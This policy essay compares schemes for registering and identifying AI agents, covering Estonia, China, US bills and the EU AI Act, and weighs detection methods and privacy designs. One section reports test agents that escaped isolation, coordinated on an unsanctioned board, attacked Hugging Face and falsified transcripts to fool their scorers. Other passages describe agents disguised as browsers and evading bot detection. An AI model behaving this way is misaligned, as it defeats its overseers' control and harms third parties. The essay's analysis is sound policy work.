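In June 2026 Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to give AI agents digital identities. The agents could act for people, companies or organisations, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*. Users could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a certain amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026).

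The draft law that followed in October was much narrower. Liina Vahtras, Estonia's economy minister, proposed an "agent code" linked to a person and stored in a shared register, which authorities could use to check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The first plan also let companies register and allowed several agents each. Now only individuals can register, with one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The draft does not appear to make registration mandatory, so there is no obvious penalty for not having a code.

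Vahtras says that people already use agents to read their emails, review their bank balances and buy flights, and that some hand over their card details to do it. She says the code would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but stresses that it would not give an agent its own identity.

The second point is stronger than the first. Even if Amir were Estonian and had registered his agent, the code wouldn't stop him from giving the agent his card number. The substitute card numbers that Visa and Mastercard use address that risk directly. A code could help if he later disputed a purchase, because the records might show that software had made it. But the airline would have to ask for the code, and a Portuguese or British airline has no particular reason to consult an Estonian register.

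The ministry allowed 12 days for comments on the draft, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had all criticised it by 19 October, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Деловые ведомости, Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of feedback. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the only government body to do so was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister.

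Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, made the most substantial objection, telling the broadcaster ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. He said the agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. An agent with broad authority and weak protection could lower the security of the whole system.

If a bank requires a customer's PIN for every transfer but lets the customer's agent order one with only a code and a password, thieves will target the agent. Cybernetica developed the technology behind Smart-ID, so it has a commercial interest in strong signatures. Still, the experience with number plates and drones supports Ansper, because a number that anyone can copy identifies honest users but can also incriminate an innocent person whose number was copied.

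Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The act also regulates the state's databases, which makes it a natural place for a new register. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026). The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, still has to pass the bill.

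With one code per person, the register can do little more than show that software took an action, because the authorities already know who the person is from the personal code. If Maria, who sold her late father's piano five times over through a sub-agent, lived in Tallinn, her one code would presumably have to cover the assistant and all 40 sub-agents. The code would lead the buyers to Maria, but she would still have to find out which agent had cheated them. That scope is sensible for a trial, but it falls far short of June's promise of agents with separately controlled powers, because a list can't enforce a spending limit unless banks and shops check it.

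### China's separate schemes

China has three initiatives on agent identity that are easy to confuse. In May 2026 the government issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Chinese "opinions" are policy documents that set goals for ministries and local governments. They influence companies, often strongly, but a company can't be fined for breaching one.

The second is a set of national standards, GB/Z 185-2026, which came with a first issue of some 2,000 identity codes for agents. Chinese standards marked GB are mandatory, and those marked GB/T are recommended. GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, the weakest kind. Two thousand codes are enough to test the format, but they won't change much until shops, banks or platforms start to ask for them.

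The third is an identity network that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry, has opened for trial. CAICT can invite companies to join but has no power to make them. These all differ from China's national online identity for people, which lets a platform confirm who a user is without receiving their name.

China's binding rules apply to agents indirectly. Since March 2022, companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launching a service. They must give their name, the type of service and algorithm, and an assessment of their own system, then show their filing number on the website or app. A company that doesn't comply can get a warning and, if it persists, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about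 $14,000). Providers of popular public-facing agents will often fall under this rule, so the state already has a list of many of them. Each filing covers a whole service, so millions of running instances could share one number.

China's mandatory labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect in September 2025 together with rules from the country's internet regulator. Companies must include the provider's name or code and a number for the content in the metadata of AI-generated files. If an agent posts a generated video, anyone who still has the original file can find out which company's system made it. The label doesn't name the user, and it does little to identify an agent that books a flight or moves money, because those actions produce no video or image to label.

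### Bills in the United States

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would register the providers of agents instead of the agents themselves. Agents from registered providers would get access to large online platforms, which providers want and platforms such as Amazon have refused. This incentive is unusual among the proposals, since most registers rely on penalties for not registering.

Warner proposed a similar design in his ACCESS Act of 2019, which Congress never passed. It would have let people appoint a company to manage their accounts on social media and messaging platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. The company would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could have revoked its registration, and the platforms would have had to give registered companies access.

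The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows what a provider register might and might not do. Amazon always knew that Perplexity made the Comet browser, but had difficulty telling which visitors were using its assistant. A register that lists Perplexity doesn't solve that unless registered agents must also sign their requests or identify themselves some other way. If they do, giving them access to large platforms in return looks reasonable for both sides, because Amazon could recognise the assistant and Perplexity could stop disguising it. Amazon might still object to losing the right to decide who uses its store, and a shop has legitimate reasons to turn some visitors away. Much depends on how a law defines a large platform and on what grounds the platform can still refuse an agent.

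The other bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, concerns standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down agents. Revoking an agent's identifier leaves the program running. To stop it, somebody has to control the computer it runs on or the model it calls. For most agents, that is the provider, the operator or a cloud company, so a shutdown standard would have to oblige one of them to act. Such a standard would be hard to apply to the agents in the home-network story, which copied themselves onto other machines.

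Neither bill is law. Both lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can introduce them again.

Some American law already applies to AI agents without relying on a register. Since July 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to mislead Californians online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. People can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot, without saying whose bot it is.

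A second California law, AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the tracing formula, this raises P(H | C, R, E), the chance that a correct entry leads to somebody who can be held responsible, but it doesn't help victims find out whom to sue.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents, as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and produces outputs such as decisions or content. It has no separate category for agents, and a provider's obligations depend mostly on what the system is for.

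The Act's register is for "high-risk" systems, such as those that filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or mark exams. Before selling one, the provider must register itself and the system in a database that the European Commission maintains. The entry includes the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name, its purpose, a short account of how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. Public authorities must also register that they are using such a system. The public can read most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

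Whether an agent has to be registered under the Act depends on what it is used for, so the same software may need registration for one task but not another. If a letting agency uses an agent to answer tenants' emails and book repairs, the use is not high-risk and nobody has to register the agent. If the agency also uses it to sort applications for a receptionist's job, that use is high-risk and the agent has to be registered. If the original provider never intended the product for recruitment, the agency itself would probably count as the provider and have to register it.

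Providers enter the information themselves. For most high-risk uses they also assess their own compliance, without an outside body. National authorities can investigate later, and a provider that fails to register risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. These fines are much larger than China's, but the EU can't impose them yet because it has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

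Even then, the register will miss most of the agents described here. Shopping assistants, coding agents and agents that post messages are not normally high-risk. An agent that breaks out of a company's internal test, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face, may have no entry because the company hasn't yet put it on the market. Each entry covers a product, so it can't distinguish one running copy from another.

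Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. If Amir's agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the waiter should learn that the caller is software, but has no right under Article 50 to know that it is Amir's agent. If the agent fills in the restaurant's online form instead, the wording of the duty probably doesn't cover it, because there is no person at the other end. The Act would then leave out the web traffic that sites have most trouble recognising.

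The Act has a separate list for the most capable models. A company that trains a model using more than 10^25 computing operations must notify the Commission, which publishes the list of models that pose "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also track and report serious incidents. This could help authorities know which company to contact when one model causes problems in many products at once.

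The EU's digital identity wallet might eventually link agents to people. Under a 2024 law, member states have to offer residents and businesses a phone app that can prove who they are and present official credentials, including proof that the holder may represent someone else. This resembles what an agent needs, but the law gives wallets to people and organisations and requires the user to have sole control, which is hard to reconcile with giving an agent control of the wallet. A separate credential for the agent, signed from the wallet, would fit the law better than lending it the wallet.

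| Scheme | What goes on the list | Reason to register | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | One agent per person | Shows which actions were software's | Bill approved by the cabinet |
| China's GB/Z 185-2026 codes | Agents | No legal duty | Guidance, first codes issued |
| CAICT's identity network | Agents | No legal duty | Open for trial |
| China's algorithm filing | Providers and their services | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Binding since 2022 |
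| US AI AGENT Act | Providers | Access to large platforms | Bill |
| EU high-risk database | Providers and their products, and public bodies that use them | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Binding from December 2027 |

The binding schemes all list companies and their products, while the schemes that list agents are either voluntary or still only bills.

### Registering the agent, the provider or the principal

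The number of entries each kind of register would need helps explain this pattern. In a hypothetical country where 200 companies provide assistants to 10 million people, and each assistant starts 20 sub-agents a day, a register of providers would need 200 entries and a register of principals 10 million. A register of every instance would have to add about 2,300 entries a second, or 200 million a day, compared with 48 million in Britain's entire vehicle register.

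The FAA registers drones in two ways. A recreational flyer pays $5 for one registration number that covers all their drones for three years, while a commercial operator pays $5 for each drone. If the same rules applied to AI agents, a person using an assistant with 40 sub-agents would pay $5 under the first rule and $205 under the second, for software that might exist for an afternoon. The fee would probably matter less than the delay, since a sub-agent can start, finish its work and shut down before a person has filled in a form.

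Checking the entries also costs money, and the amount depends on the country. Estonia has already verified nearly everyone who would register, so adding a code to an existing identity is cheap. The United States has no national identity card, so a register of principals there would need checks similar to those banks run on new customers. Any country could manage to check 200 companies.

| Register of | Entries in the example | A lookup leads to | Where it fails |
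|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 200 | A company that may know the customer | People who run their own agents |
| Principals | 10 million | The person who answers for the agent | Straw principals, or several agents under one name |
| Instances | 200 million more each day | One running copy, and its principal if somebody recorded the link | Operators who number their agents carelessly or dishonestly |

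A provider register costs little to run because it leaves most of the work to the provider. Maria's five buyers could use it to find the company behind her assistant, but they would then have to get her name from that company, perhaps with a court order. This works only if the company kept records and has to hand them over. British law makes car keepers name the driver. A similar duty on providers, with a minimum period for keeping logs, would probably help victims more than a larger register would.

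The sanction is harder to get right. Removing a provider from the list would cut off all its customers at once, and a government would hesitate to do that to a company with a million users over one fraud. The marketplace had the same problem with Maria's shared key, on a much smaller scale. Fines can be proportionate, but they don't stop an agent from continuing to take people's money.

A provider register also misses people who download an open model and run an agent at home, because there is no provider to ask about them. They may be the people most likely to have something to hide. A law could treat such a person as the provider, as the AI Act does with the letting agency, but it would then rely on that person to register.

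### Proposals for registering agents, and the case against

Scholars have been more willing than legislators to propose registering the agents themselves. Kevin Werbach, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, sets out a registration framework in *Agents, Inc.* Its title brings to mind the company register, which has an advantage over the vehicle register as a model because founders get limited liability in return for registering. Arbel and colleagues' A-corp relies on the same incentive.

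But company registers can also be unreliable. For most of its history, Britain's Companies House accepted new companies without checking who was behind them, for as little as £12. In 2013 Kevin Brewer, a businessman, registered a company in the name of Vince Cable, the minister then responsible for company law, to show how easy it was. The authorities prosecuted Brewer, who had to pay more than £12,000, but compulsory identity checks for new directors did not begin until November 2025. An agent register run the way Companies House was in 2013 would have given Maria's buyers a name, but possibly a false one.

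Hadfield and colleagues' workshop proposed that a third party should keep the register. A registrar independent of AI companies is less likely to overlook a big provider's mistakes, and one independent of the government is harder to turn into a surveillance tool. But an independent registrar needs funding. If agents' owners pay and can choose between registrars, the registrars have a reason to be lenient, which is how certificate authorities came to sign so much malware. A single registrar with a public budget avoids that incentive but is less independent of the state.

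One argument against registering agents is that courts can already hold a principal to an agent's deal without a register. American law has dealt with "electronic agents" since at least 2000, when the federal E-SIGN Act confirmed that a contract is not invalid merely because software helped to make it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A register only helps to find the principal, and other records often do that already.

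The second argument is about whether agencies can make registration work. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that registration, disclosure, licensing and auditing can fail to solve the problems they were meant for, because of technical limits or because the responsible institutions lack the capacity. For agents, the technical difficulty is that nobody has settled when a copied, merged or updated agent becomes a new one, so two honest operators could fill in the same form differently.

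Critics also object that registration burdens individuals most. A large provider can assign a compliance team to the paperwork, but a student who writes an agent to sort her own email has no such team. She might give up or continue unregistered, and neither would protect anyone. Google responded to this objection to its Android rules by offering free accounts to students and hobbyists. An agent law could similarly exempt agents that only access their owner's accounts.

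These arguments are stronger against a general register of agents than against the narrower schemes. A register of 200 providers doesn't have to settle when one agent becomes two. Where an agent moves large sums or makes decisions about other people, the burden of registering it is small compared with the harm it could do. A register of principals limited to those uses would be much smaller than one covering everybody with an assistant, and banks already know the names of most of the people who would be on it.

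## Agents that avoid identification

However narrow a register is, a fraudster can decline to join it. Spelled out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who intend harm cause most of the harm that AI agents do.
2. These people can stay off a register at little cost.
3. An unregistered agent can do nearly everything a registered one can.
4. A register therefore covers only harmless agents and burdens their owners for nothing.

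Nobody has good figures on how much of the harm agents cause is intended. Agents operated by Anthropic and OpenAI sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police and attacked Hugging Face, but neither company had wanted them to. Such companies would presumably register their agents if the law required it.

A determined person can easily stay off a register. A drone pilot can fly without the transmitter that identifies the drone, and malware makers who need a valid signature can buy one.

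The weakest premise is that an unregistered agent can do nearly everything a registered one can. This is true today because hardly anyone asks an agent for its registration, but it would become false if banks and shops refused unregistered agents. The conclusion also fails if every harmful agent stays off the register, because a missing registration would then be evidence against an agent.

### What a missing registration reveals

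An invented example shows how strong that evidence could be. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 agents, 1% of them are harmful, and owners register 95% of the harmless agents but only 20% of the harmful ones.

The register then lists 940,500 harmless agents and 2,000 harmful ones, so about 0.2% of registered agents are harmful. Another 49,500 harmless agents and 8,000 harmful ones are unregistered, so about 14% of unregistered agents are harmful. A bank that knows only that an agent is unregistered should be far more careful with it than with a registered one.

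Six in seven unregistered agents are harmless, so a platform that refuses them all turns away about six harmless agents for every harmful one it stops. This is worthwhile only if a harmful agent does, on average, more than six times as much harm as turning away a harmless one. That is probably the case for bank transfers, but probably not for reading news articles.

The result depends heavily on who registers:

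| Harmless agents registered | Harmful agents registered | Harmful share of the unregistered | Harmless agents refused per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 14% | 6 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.6% | 62 |
| 99.5% | 20% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 95% | 80% | 3.9% | 25 |

When only half of the harmless agents are registered, as might happen in a new scheme, a missing registration is very weak evidence that an agent is harmful. Gatekeepers that start refusing unregistered agents too early would mostly turn away people who hadn't heard of the register. The last row shows what could happen once refusals begin to hurt harmful operators and they register under false or borrowed names. A missing registration then becomes weaker evidence, although these operators have had to pay for a name and may have left a trail.

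Websites currently give harmless agents a reason to stay unmarked. Chen and colleagues found that 18–28% of popular sites refused requests that used the names of AI agents and crawlers, while 0.5% refused requests that used the name of the Firefox browser. An honest owner who can't prove an agent's identity can therefore reach more sites by letting it pass as a browser. Each owner who does so adds a harmless agent to the unmarked group, which makes a missing mark a less reliable sign that an agent is harmful.

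### Ways of avoiding identification

Some agents carry no identifier because their owners run them at home, without a provider, on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many people do this for privacy or to save money.

Other agents work inside the user's own browser and look like the user, even if nobody means to hide them.

An agent may also carry a valid identifier that leads to a straw principal, much as some New York drivers' plates lead to a relative. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state system that would link agents to verified people, and acknowledges that a "definite" legal person is not always the responsible one. The system verifies each person once and lets them link several agents to themselves, so one willing straw principal could cover many agents.

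Straw principals are easier to deter than to detect. If the law holds the registered person liable until they name whoever ran the agent, lending out a name becomes risky, and people should charge more to do it. A registrar can also look for individuals who have registered an implausible number of agents. Neither measure protects people whose identity was stolen, and a strict liability rule would punish them for someone else's fraud.

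An agent that uses stolen credentials can be traced only to the victim, who has a reason to report the theft and have the credentials revoked. Shared credentials are harder to deal with because everyone involved may be content with the arrangement.

Victims might identify a foreign operator but be unable to enforce a judgment against it. For example, a victim in Leeds might learn the name of a company in a country whose courts won't enforce a British judgment. Banks and websites can help by accepting only registers from countries that cooperate, but this would also exclude honest people in other countries.

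Finally, an agent may do something its operator never intended. The operator is often easy to find and willing to cooperate, but the agent may go somewhere nobody planned, without the identifier it would carry on its normal work.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's shopping assistant in the Comet browser is the best-known agent that appears to websites as its user. Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. In its lawsuit, Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, broke the store's terms, made shopping worse and created privacy risks.

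The courts disagreed about whose permission counts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the district court granted the March injunction because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal, then overturned it, reasoning that the customer was the one using Amazon's computers. It reached the same conclusion under California's computer fraud statute. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on how such laws apply to AI agents.

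The judges also found that the other tests for an injunction, including the public interest, favoured Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The request failed, and the case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon can still pursue it but has no injunction in the meantime.

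Amazon would have learned nothing new from a register of principals, because the assistant shops through the customer's own account and Amazon already has that customer's name, address and card number. It lacked only a marker showing which visits came from software.

Perplexity had a good commercial reason to withhold that mark, since Amazon had said it would not let the assistant in. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would weaken that reason by making large platforms admit registered agents on fair terms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as creating a separate "door" for agents, where platforms could impose security requirements and revoke a malicious agent's access. Platforms would have to report each refusal to the Federal Trade Commission. But the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user, which is how Comet works. Perplexity would use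 the separate access only if it worked about as well as the access its customers already have.

### Would identifiers have helped Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because nobody there knew whose agents were involved. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

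| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face |
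| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies compare records |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The missing link in the tracing formula was the first, P(C), because the agents carried no identifier. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, so recording was not the problem. Once the companies had shared information, it was not hard to find someone to hold responsible, because OpenAI is a large American company that admitted its part.

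Identifiers would probably not have led to much earlier detection of the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts and flagged a suspicious combination of them. Detection was based on behaviour, and an intruder with stolen credentials can look like a legitimate user until it does something odd. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that one of the agents was in the system for about two and a half days before the main attack. Requiring every agent to carry a signature might have made it stand out sooner, but only if Hugging Face could tell agents from the ordinary scripts that run on its servers.

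Attribution could have been much faster. The companies made the connection on 20 July by matching credentials that OpenAI had found with ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI also reports that the name of one of its servers had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. That name was in effect an unintended identifier. If a public register had linked it to a security contact at OpenAI, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI before OpenAI, as a concerned customer, called Hugging Face.

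OpenAI stopped the tests only after its own alert on 19 July about agents that were by then misusing its systems. If Hugging Face had identified the source when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests three days earlier, which could have prevented some harm.

This assumes that the agents would have carried identifiers, which is doubtful. OpenAI did not expect them to reach Hugging Face, and they got out by routes it had not planned for, so an identifier added at the planned exit would have been missing. They might also have tampered with any identifier they could reach. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, to try to mislead the software that scored them. An identifier is therefore more reliable if the operator's infrastructure attaches it and the agent can't alter it.

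Identifiers for each instance would have been more useful inside OpenAI. The agents chose their own names, often after their tasks. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. Its investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. It would have been easier to see which agent did what if OpenAI had assigned each one a number and recorded it in logs that the agents couldn't edit.

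Hugging Face also had trouble identifying itself when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A credential for verified security teams could have solved this problem. Instead, Hugging Face, a victim of the attack, switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and a register would most likely miss self-hosted agents of this kind.

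### Detecting agents that don't declare themselves

A website must detect unmarked agents before it can refuse them. Researchers have usually tested detection by building a website, sending agents and people to it, and training a classifier on the differences in their connections, browsers and behaviour.

| Study | What it tested | Result under good conditions | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
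| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 56 students | Near-perfect | F1 of 0.63 on an unfamiliar task, using behaviour alone |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, other automated tools, the researchers | 99.3% correct | 59.6% correct using network addresses alone |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, people, web crawlers | 100% correct | F1 just over 0.6 after three requests |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1,025 sessions by one agent | Caught every agent | Human-or-bot detectors took 30–39% of agents for people |

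*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) obtained its near-perfect result by tracking how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. When the detector was trained without one of the three tasks, its F1 score on that task fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses agents or raises false alarms. Adding browser details brought the score back above 0.93, although those details partly reflect the particular computers in the study. The detector needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance.

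Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that a detector which identified every visitor correctly from a full visit was much less reliable after three requests. A shop can wait until checkout to identify a visitor, but a news site has usually served the article before the detector has seen enough requests to be reliable.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* that many detectors fail because they offer only two answers, human or bot. Three of the four two-way detectors they tried mistook between 30% and 39% of agent visits for human ones. When they added "agent" as a third answer, they caught every agent visit. The test was easier than real-world detection, though. The agent was always Claude using one common automation tool, and the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, so the classifier may partly have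 learned to tell the tasks apart.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In one study, a detector that used a single measure of mouse movement flagged every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent.

Existing defences can fail to stop agents that are still recognisable. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) tested six agents on sites with defences such as CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Two of them, both running on the user's own computer, passed every defence. The researchers could still recognise all six afterwards by combining several kinds of evidence, and some settings advertised as stealthy made agents easier to recognise. Agents on the user's computer were the hardest to spot because they share the user's network address and browser. The only human visitors in the study were the researchers, on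 two computers, so the results give little idea of how often the method would mistake other people for agents.

Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free tools, which fully blocked only one of their seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) later found that Wang and colleagues' own detector classed every session as human once researchers gave the agents humanlike input. Detection rates are high today partly because most agents don't try to hide.

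None of these studies measured false alarms among a large and varied group of real visitors, and even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose an online shop gets 1,000,000 visits from people and 40,000 from undeclared agents in a day, and its detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It flags 39,600 agents and 10,000 people. If 1% of the flagged agents are harmful, the detector catches 396 harmful agents, and about 25 people face a challenge for each one. The detector would probably flag people with unusual browsers, or with disabilities that change how they type or use a mouse, more often than others.

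Websites usually respond to a suspicious visitor with a CAPTCHA. Some agents now solve them, so the extra work falls increasingly on humans. Fayolle and colleagues warn that stacking several CAPTCHAs could make sites much harder for people to use.

### Who would refuse unmarked agents

Detecting an agent is enough for a site that only wants to turn it away, but not for a victim who wants compensation. He and colleagues argue that one can observe an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. A gatekeeper that requires registration before a risky action can both turn away unregistered agents and help victims find someone to sue.

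Banks and card companies have the strongest reason to detect agents that avoid identification. They often bear the cost of fraud, they already have to verify who their customers are, and they process payments, where an agent can do the most direct financial damage. They can also ask the customer to confirm a payment instead of rejecting it, so mistakenly flagging a harmless agent does much less harm.

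Shops have mixed motives for blocking agents, because a shop that turns away an agent trying to buy something may lose the sale to a competitor. Amazon had commercial reasons to object to Perplexity's assistant that smaller shops may not share. Mandatory registration might therefore work better for sellers on a marketplace, where fraud is costly, than for buyers.

Companies that handle traffic for many websites could refuse unmarked agents on the largest scale. Cloudflare alone served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. But outsiders can't easily see these companies' decisions. Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries account for most refusals of declared AI agents, and that 88% of refusals of AI page fetchers did not appear in the sites' robots.txt files, which tell automated visitors what they may access. An agent's owner can't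 easily correct a mistake without knowing who refused the agent and why. The AI AGENT Act's requirement to report refusals would help, but only on the large platforms it covers.

Cloud companies and model providers, unlike websites, can stop an agent altogether by closing the account it depends on. But they lose a paying customer each time, and they usually see only part of what the agent is doing. They can't shut down an agent that someone runs at home on an open-weight model, though that agent still needs a bank to move money and a platform to reach most of its victims.

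## Privacy costs and ways to reduce them

If banks and platforms refuse agents without identifiers, people with nothing to hide will give theirs one, and every service those agents visit can log it. These logs can reveal more than records of a car's number plate, which show where the car has been. Because the same assistant handles its owner's searches, purchases, messages and health questions, its identifier can link them all.

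In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. They could do this because all her searches carried the same number. An agent's log would probably reveal more, since people type a few words into a search engine but explain their situation to an agent that acts for them.

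### One identifier at thirty services

Suppose Amir uses the agent that bought the ticket to Lisbon at 30 services over a month. A pharmacy sees an order for heart tablets, a recruitment site sees an application for a job in Lisbon, and a travel insurer sees a form that doesn't mention a heart condition. If the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, any two services can match their records. A data broker that bought all 30 logs could merge them into one file, and the delivery address from the pharmacy would identify Amir. The insurer could use the file to refuse a claim.

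A pairwise pseudonym is an identifier that differs for each service. One way to make them is to combine a secret with the name of the service:

```
pseudonym = H(secret, name of service)
```

H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The results look unrelated to anyone without the secret:

| Service | Fixed identifier | Pairwise pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | A7 | 81f3 |
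| Pharmacy | A7 | c20e |
| Insurer | A7 | 5b9d |

The pharmacy sees the identifier c20e each time, so it can still recognise the agent, keep its order history or ban it. But it can't find c20e in the insurer's log. The agent also needs a separate signing key for each service, because a public key that appears in 30 logs is itself a fixed identifier.

Other details can undo this protection. If the agent gives the same email address to 12 of the 30 services, 66 of the 435 pairs of services can still merge their records. Email aliases and a different substitute card number for each shop would help, but a delivery address is harder to vary. Even sparse records can single people out. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to distinguish 90% of them.

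Using a different pseudonym for each service also prevents honest services from warning each other about fraudsters. A marketplace that catches one can ban the pseudonym it knows, but the next marketplace knows the same person under a different pseudonym.

### Who can reveal the principal

A court can find Amir only if someone can link the pseudonyms to him. The designs differ mainly in who can do this.

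In the EU's digital identity wallet, users hold their own credentials and choose what to show. They could, for example, prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Amir and colleagues point out that users could also choose to show nothing, which makes accountability voluntary, and that an agent making thousands of decisions can't ask its user about each one. There is also no built-in way to find a user who refuses to cooperate.

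EU law forbids credential issuers from tracking how people use their credentials without permission. But in the formats planned for the EU's digital identity wallet, the issuer's signature on a credential is the same every time the holder shows it, so if a service passes the signature back, the issuer can recognise the user. Giving each user a batch of single-use copies, each with a different signature, stops services from matching signatures among themselves, but the issuer can still recognise the signatures it made.

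In an escrow design, a third party holds the link between an agent and its user and discloses it only through a legal process, so the user does not control disclosure. The third-party registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would give agents pairwise pseudonyms. A service could ignore the pseudonym, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry for more about the agent. A neutral party would keep the sensitive data and release some or all of it only if the agent had caused harm. The weakness of escrow is that a thief can hack the third party and a government can order it to open its files.

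Threshold schemes divide the secret among several organisations. If the number that unlocks Amir's record is 7, a registrar can draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give a court the point (1, 10), a data protection office the point (2, 13) and a civil-liberties group the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off 7 where it crosses the vertical axis. A line through a single point could cross the axis at any number, so one point reveals nothing about the secret. Replacing the line with a curve lets the registrar require, for example, three organisations out of five. The registrar also knows the number in this simplified example, but in real schemes the organisations can generate the secret jointly and open one record without giving anyone the means to open the rest.

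The benefit of requiring several organisations to cooperate depends on how independent they are. Suppose each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request. Such a request then succeeds 10% of the time with a single holder, but about 0.9% of the time if any three of five must agree and they decide independently. If one government appoints all five and can pressure them together, the 0.9% rises towards 10%. If each organisation is unreachable 10% of the time, also independently, at least three are available for a proper request 99.1% of the time.

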